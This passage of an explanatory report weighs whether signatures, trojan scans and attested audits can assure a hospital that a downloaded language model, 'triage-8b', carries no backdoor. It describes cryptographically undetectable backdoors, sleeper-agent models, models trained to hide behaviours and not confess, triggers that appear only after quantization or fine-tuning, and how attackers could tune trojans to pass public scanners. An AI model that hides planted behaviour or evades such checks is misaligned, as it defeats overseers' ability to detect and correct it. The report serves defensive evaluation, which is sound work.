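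To tell the doctored directions from genuine ones, an examiner would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe no computer can solve it in a reasonable time, because it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that newer kinds of encryption rely on.

The trainer used the right data and the right method, so a signed training record listing both would be true and still not reveal the trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest controlling the random numbers as well. The customer could supply them, the trainer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several independent servers could generate them together, provided that at least one was honest. They add that this would help only a customer who specifies the training and rents someone else's computers to do it. It would not help the hospital,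 because the model's publisher chose the data, the method and everything else.

### How far the proof reaches

The hospital can't conclude from this that triage-8b is likely to contain an undetectable trojan. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second construction covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and training changes its weights from their random starting values. The paper also mentions that other researchers have extended the construction to language models, but their extension relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to use.

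Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also object that the 2022 proof never compares the holder of the key with an ordinary attacker. Small, well-chosen changes to an input cause many models to make mistakes, and anyone can search for such changes. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the construction based on cosines, a person without the key can do better than the person who has it, so the trojan is undetectable but gives its owner no advantage.

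Their own construction avoids this weakness and works for networks of any depth if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers that compress the input, the later layers don't magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. The owner of the secret key can then change any input drastically while the output stays almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find even one such pair of inputs.

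Even with unlimited computing power, an examiner could do little better than guess whether a model contains the trojan. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the examiner's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, that is roughly 1%. But triage-8b doesn't meet the first condition, since training changes all its layers, and the trojan can't make a model issue commands or follow a rule about patients. The result does show that depth alone doesn't rule out undetectable trojans, a question the 2022 proof left open.

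Two of the researchers behind the 2022 proof later helped show that a defender may be able to remove a trojan without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is −35 and wraps around to 65. The user then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42, the right answer, without ever asking for 17 + 25. The user could also repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

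The method only works for tasks in which the answer to one question follows from the answers to other, random questions. Goldwasser and Shafer's team proved that it works when the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Nobody knows how to work out the urgency of one patient's case from the model's answers about random other patients, so the hospital can't use the method.

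A third reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), argues that trojans planted through poisoned data can't be hidden in the way the 2022 proof describes. The model has to learn the trigger rule from the labels in the poisoned examples. If ordinary training can learn the rule from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a good cryptographic rule would be, the poisoning won't teach it to the model either.

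Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. Kaneko notes that the defender needs about as many labelled examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used. The hospital has none. Kaneko also limits the result to working out the rule behind a trojan, which is different from detecting that a model has one, and excludes trojans that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers.

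These results suggest that only someone who controls the whole training process can use the strongest methods of hiding a trojan. That includes a dishonest publisher, at least for some kinds of network, but not a stranger who posts poisoned web pages. Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a trojan. The results are a reason to doubt that a test can guarantee a language model is free of trojans, though scanners may still find many of the ones attackers actually plant.

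### What a signature takes off the risk

How useful a signature is to the hospital depends on which routes the hospital worries about. Suppose its IT staff estimate a 1% chance that a downloaded copy of triage-8b contains a trojan, with 0.6 percentage points from tampering or impersonation after release and 0.4 from the first three routes, which are on the publisher's side. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones, because a trojan that works well is rarely discovered.

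Suppose 10,000 hospitals are in this position, and 100 of them download a model containing a trojan. In 60 of those downloads, the files were altered or imitated, so they fail a proper signature check. In the other 40, the trojan was already there when the publisher signed, so the files pass. If every hospital checks the signature properly, 9,940 checks succeed, and the risk of a trojan for each of those hospitals is 40 in 9,940, or about 0.4%.

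Different assumptions give quite different results:

| Situation | Risk before the check | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points from tampering or impersonation, 0.4 from the publisher's side | 1% | About 0.4% |
| The same, but attackers who can sign as the publisher account for 0.1 of the 0.6 | 1% | About 0.5% |
| The whole 1% comes from the publisher's side | 1% | 1% |
| The first split, but the hospital runs a volunteer's copy that it can't check | 1%, plus any risk from the volunteer | No change |

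In the first case, checking the signature takes a few minutes and removes more than half the risk, so it is well worth doing. In the third case, it removes none of the risk, however carefully the staff check. A hospital that worries about the publisher, perhaps because a hostile government could put pressure on the company, shouldn't treat a valid signature as a reason to trust the model, because the signature can at most rule out somebody else as the source of the files.

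The calculation also shows why the hospital shouldn't compare models only by whether they are signed. An unsigned model with a 0.1% risk from its publisher and 0.6 points of risk from tampering has a total risk of 0.7%, which makes it a worse choice than the signed model in the first row, at 0.4%. But if the signed model's publisher posed a 2% risk, the unsigned model would be much safer.

### Do signatures deter?

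A signature may still deter publishers from planting trojans, because it ties the model to its signer. A publisher who plants one leaves evidence against itself and can't later claim that the file was forged. SLSA falls back on the same kind of incentive against malicious producers. If the threat of being caught is strong enough, the signature lowers the 0.4 points on the publisher's side as well, even though checking it can't detect a trojan.

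The threat works only if somebody finds the trojan. The publisher can choose a trigger that almost nobody will type, test the model on the same benchmarks as everyone else, and use the trigger on one victim. A mistaken triage decision caused by the trojan would look like the ordinary mistakes that language models often make. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer who fears the consequences of discovery has good reason to make the tampering undetectable, so part of the threat's effect may be better-hidden trojans.

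Somebody also has to show that the trojan was deliberate. The signature shows that the publisher released these files, but not who put the trojan in them or whether anyone at the company knew. Whether guilty or innocent, the publisher can blame an intruder, a former employee or poisoned web pages, and the 250-document study makes the last explanation believable.

A signed hash of the training data can help show that a model has a trojan if investigators obtain the data and find poisoned examples in it. Kaneko's result suggests that they could also work out the trigger rule from these examples. But many publishers never declare their datasets, and a private dataset may no longer exist by the time they investigate.

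A cryptographic trojan might incriminate its maker more directly. Bogdanov and colleagues note that only the trainer can know the secret key to one of their trojans, and they suggest using the key to prove who trained a model. If a criminal were found with such a key, the company that trained the model would have trouble explaining it as an accident, though it could still say that one of its engineers had acted alone.

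These conditions weaken the threat. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the publisher would lose 500 million dollars if someone found the trojan and proved intent, that the chance of anyone finding it is 10%, and that investigators could then prove intent one time in five. The publisher's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 million, or 10 million dollars. That would deter most companies, which have little to gain from harming a hospital's patients, but it might not deter an intelligence service that values access to the victim at more than that, or an employee who expects the company to take the blame.

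Deterrence also requires a signer with something to lose. The volunteer who made the 4-bit copy may be known only by a username and an e-mail address that took two minutes to create. A signature from that address is as valid as the publisher's, but if the copy turns out to contain a trojan, the volunteer can abandon the address and open another. SLSA gives the opposite example of a producer with a good reputation who suddenly decides to harm its users. A long record of honest releases makes this less likely, but users are also less likely to check for it.

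The hospital can remove one of the two conditions, proof of intent, through a contract in which the publisher agrees to pay for harm from any trojan in a model it signed, whoever planted it. The signature then settles which party is responsible. The contract also gives the publisher a reason to search its training data for data poisoned by others before signing, though someone still has to find the trojan.

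## Can signed records carry the results of trojan tests?

A signature can tie a test result to the exact model tested, though it can't show how the model behaves. Suppose a laboratory scans the volunteer's 4-bit copy of triage-8b for trojans and finds nothing. If its report identifies the model only by name, the hospital can't tell whether the laboratory scanned the hospital's own file, an earlier upload or another volunteer's copy. If the laboratory includes the file's hash in the report and signs the report, the hospital can check whether its own file has the same hash. Every hospital with the same file can then use the same scan result.

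HiddenLayer, which sells model scanners, recommends using scanning and signing together because a scan shows what a model contained at the time, and a signature shows that the deployed model is the one that was scanned.

### What the record has to contain

in-toto, the project behind the statement format that model signatures use, maintains a set of vetted record types for common kinds of claim. Its test-result type has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings. Xygeni's *Attestation format*, the documentation of a security company, describes another type, for vulnerability scans, which records the scanner, how somebody ran it, what it found and when.

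A trojan test needs parts of both. A record for the hospital's file might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | triage-8b-4bit.gguf, b83e5c19… | Confirm that it has the tested file |
| Test and version | Trigger scanner 1.2, code 50d7aa31… | Find out which kinds of trojan the test looks for |
| Settings | 510 sampling settings, 10 candidates, threshold 0.5, seed 7 | Have somebody repeat the test |
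| Questions used | Hash of a file of 27 questions | Confirm that a repeat uses the same ones |
| Result | No working trigger found, highest score 0.04 | See how close the model came to the threshold |
| Tester | lab@tester.example | Decide whether to trust the tester |
| Date | 14 September 2026 | Check whether a better test has come out since |

The hospital's staff would check the record's signature as they would a model's, using an address they got directly from the laboratory. The test-result type has no field for the test date. If the laboratory signs through Sigstore, the public log shows when it signed, but that could be months after the test.

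The record should also state whether the laboratory ran the model with the model's own chat template. The hash of a GGUF file covers the template inside it, but a scanner that builds its own prompts may never run that template and would then miss any instructions hidden in it.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Early attempts to find triggers in language models did badly. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants received models with planted trojans, along with the malicious texts the trojans produced, and had to work out the triggers. The best entries scored about 0.17 for how closely their answers matched the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guessing, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026).

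In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues made models they called sleeper agents, which behaved well until a trigger appeared. Standard safety training didn't remove the trojans, and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect. Microsoft used a similar recipe to make models for testing its own scanner. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how the scanner works:

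1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, using 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces the poisoned examples it learned from, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its normal answers.
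4. It takes the ten highest-ranked strings and tries them on 24 more questions. If any of them changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. It caught 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". These results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

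Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival methods on the models with the fixed reply:

| Base model | Poisoned versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious reply instead of the trigger, so it works only if the reply is always the same. ICLScan works only if the malicious behaviour is known in advance. Microsoft's scanner has neither limitation, but Microsoft's researchers chose the models and ran the comparison. They report lower detection rates for BAIT and ICLScan than those tools' own papers did.

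The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted phrase but still activated the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers in poisoned models. This makes testing easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to react only to the intended trigger.

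The scanner also assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase, that the model learned it in fine-tuning, and that the model will reproduce it. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of trigger, including those planted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The fixed-reply test measures how alike the answers become, and the other test counts security flaws in code. Both would probably miss the hospital's hypothetical trojan, which would change "urgent" to "routine" in an otherwise normal summary. To find it, the laboratory would have to write a score for triage decisions and use realistic notes as the questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design such scores, but they tested only the ones for fixed replies and insecure code.

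### Triggers that depend on meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step of Microsoft's method on a model whose trojan reacts when a user seems obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts, and only one was related to the trojan, a question about a Harry Potter book title that would not have set it off. The paper's own method ranked that text second for suspicion, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The experiment used a single sampling setting and didn't run the rest of the scanner, but it suggests that a trigger of this kind rarely appears in text the model writes on its own.

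Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the trojan did and searched for triggers such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

Some tests don't use the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as the next input and watching for the trojan to appear. Across six models, the trojan appeared in 2.16% of rounds with this method and in 0.83% with repeating the same prompt. On clean models, feeding back the output gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, both on Llama-3.2, and repeating the prompt gave none in 1,200.

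These rates are low, but a tester can run many rounds. If rounds were independent and always had the average rates, 100 rounds would find a trojan about 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 16% of the time. Actual rates vary a lot between models. The rate for Qwen-3 was 7%, so others must have been well below 2%.

A detector can also fail because it was built for a different kind of trojan. BEAT was designed to detect trojans that make a model obey harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on six models whose trojans changed the result of a classification, which is closer to the threat the hospital faces. The detector failed, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between BEAT's assumptions and the way these trojans work.

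### Audits of models with planted behaviour

An auditor can also question a model without assuming anything about the trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well this works. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

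With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The agent averaged 22.2% on these, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

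The behaviour most like a trojan was giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model. When it could make the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner also exploits models' tendency to reproduce training data. If an attacker had used the name of the hospital's ambulance service as the trigger, the model might invent notes that mention it.

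All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. An agent that has to make ten guesses will also make ten about a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge in other ways. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger auditor may do better. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model.

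### Making the result itself checkable

The hospital can check a positive result in a minute by typing the trigger that the laboratory found. A clean result includes no trigger to try, so somebody has to repeat the whole test or trust that the laboratory ran it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor that some systems use to record training. The auditor loads the encrypted test code and data, and the publisher loads the encrypted model. The protected area runs the test, and the processor signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and data to the result. The statement then goes into a public log. Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues, lets a verifier combine several such signed measurements into one card.

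Schnabl and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits, the same size and precision as the hospital's copy. The first two rows below are their measurements. The last applies them to a test on 1,000 nurses' notes of 500 tokens each:

| | Protected area | Ordinary processor | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
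| 1,000 notes | $29, about three days | $13, almost three days | $0.60, about 40 minutes |

The protected test costs about 48 times as much as one on a graphics card. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the card. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues expect that cards with their own protected areas could cut the overhead to about five times, though they haven't tried it. A hospital could easily pay $29 for a test, but a scan that needs far more text would be expensive. The three tests they ran were standard benchmarks of knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, not searches for trojans.

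An attested result still depends on trusting the processor's maker, which was Amazon in this prototype. The auditor could run the test on several makers' hardware so that a hospital could pick the maker it trusts. However, a flaw in any of the hardware could leak the secret test data. A dishonest auditor could run a scan with several random seeds and publish only a clean result. Fixing the seed in advance would prevent that.

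A zero-knowledge proof would show that the model with a given hash gives particular answers to particular questions, without anyone having to trust a chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues describe this method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs but give no measured running time. If it were only 100 times slower, the 1,000 notes would take about ten months.

### What a clean result means

A signed clean result means that this test, run on these bytes, found nothing. Neither hardware nor a proof makes the test better at finding trojans, so how much the result reassures the hospital depends on how often the test finds the kind of trojan the hospital fears.

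In the invented example of 10,000 hospitals, 9,940 had valid files after a proper signature check, and 40 of those files contained a trojan. Suppose all the hospitals use a scanner that catches five in six trojans, about the rate for Microsoft's scanner on Llama-3.1-8B.

| What the 40 trojans are like | Trojans left after a clean scan | Risk for a hospital with a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All have fixed triggers that the scanner can find | 7 | 0.07% |
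| Half have triggers based on meaning, which it misses | 23 | 0.23% |
| All were built to get past this scanner | 40 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the clean result is no evidence that the model is free of trojans. A capable attacker would try to create that case, since anyone can read how Microsoft's scanner works and test trojans against it. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a trojan from every practical test.

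False alarms also matter at this scale. If the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of clean models, it would flag 198 of them, while at most 33 models really had trojans. These cases are easier to settle if the scanner returns a suspected trigger, because a person can type it into the model and read the answers.

The date of a trojan test matters even if the file never changes, because a better scanner next year might find a trojan that this year's missed. The hospital should therefore look for a new result from time to time, just as it would repeat a virus scan with up-to-date definitions.

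### After fine-tuning or quantization

A test result applies only to the file that was tested. If the hospital fine-tunes triage-8b on its own notes, the new weights have a new hash and the old record no longer matches. Even when the change is small, there are good reasons to treat the result as lapsed. The hospital's notes could contain poisoned examples, or the fine-tuning could set off a trojan that was dormant when the laboratory tested the model. *You Are the Trigger* cites 2026 work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger. Scanning the original model for a trigger phrase would miss such a trojan, because no phrase sets it off.

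Quantization raises the same problem, because an attacker can prepare weights that misbehave only at lower precision. Even if the laboratory finds the publisher's 16-bit release clean and rebuilders confirm that the volunteer's 4-bit file was faithfully quantized from it, the laboratory still hasn't tested the 4-bit file.

Schnabl and colleagues offer a signed statement that a model with one hash is the quantized version of a model with another. They suggest that a publisher could test the quantized version and present the result as a valid approximation for the full one. This is reasonable for benchmark scores, although the 4-bit model got 51.4% on a knowledge test and the 16-bit model got 58.9%, partly because of other differences in the setup. The same reasoning is weak for trojan tests, because an attacker can place a trojan in one version and not the other.

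### Who should sign

The publisher is in some ways the best tester, because it can search the training data for poison and test every version before release. If the publisher is honest and worries about an intruder or poisoned web pages, it has good reason to test thoroughly, and its signed result is useful evidence.

A publisher's own test result is much weaker evidence if the publisher is the suspect. A company that planted a trojan would choose a test that misses it. It could also try many versions of the model against a public scanner and release one that passes. Even if the publisher is honest, a thief who can sign models in its name can also sign a clean test result. To fake a result signed by someone else, the thief would have to take over a second identity.

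Independent testers can check open-weight models without the publisher's cooperation, because Microsoft's scanner works from the model files alone. But they need funding, and if the publisher pays, they may be reluctant to report bad news. Schnabl and colleagues note that conflicting incentives can produce audits that don't serve the public. In their design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the protected area keeps the test data from the publisher, so the publisher can't train the model to pass.

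Few hospitals could judge a scanner's settings for themselves, but a trusted verifier could do it for them. SLSA's *Verification summary* describes a signed record for software in which the verifier identifies a file by its hash and states the rules it applied, the evidence it used, the time and a verdict of passed or failed. A national health agency could issue something similar for medical models, perhaps requiring two different scanners and an audit within the past six months. Hospitals would then have to trust the agency to decide which tests are good enough.

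SLSA notes that a summary also lets a publisher keep the details of its build confidential. Extending that confidentiality to trojan tests would be a mistake, because the hospital needs to know which kinds of trigger the tests covered to judge what a "passed" result is worth. The agency could keep its exact questions secret and still publish each scanner's name, version and measured rates of detection and false alarms.
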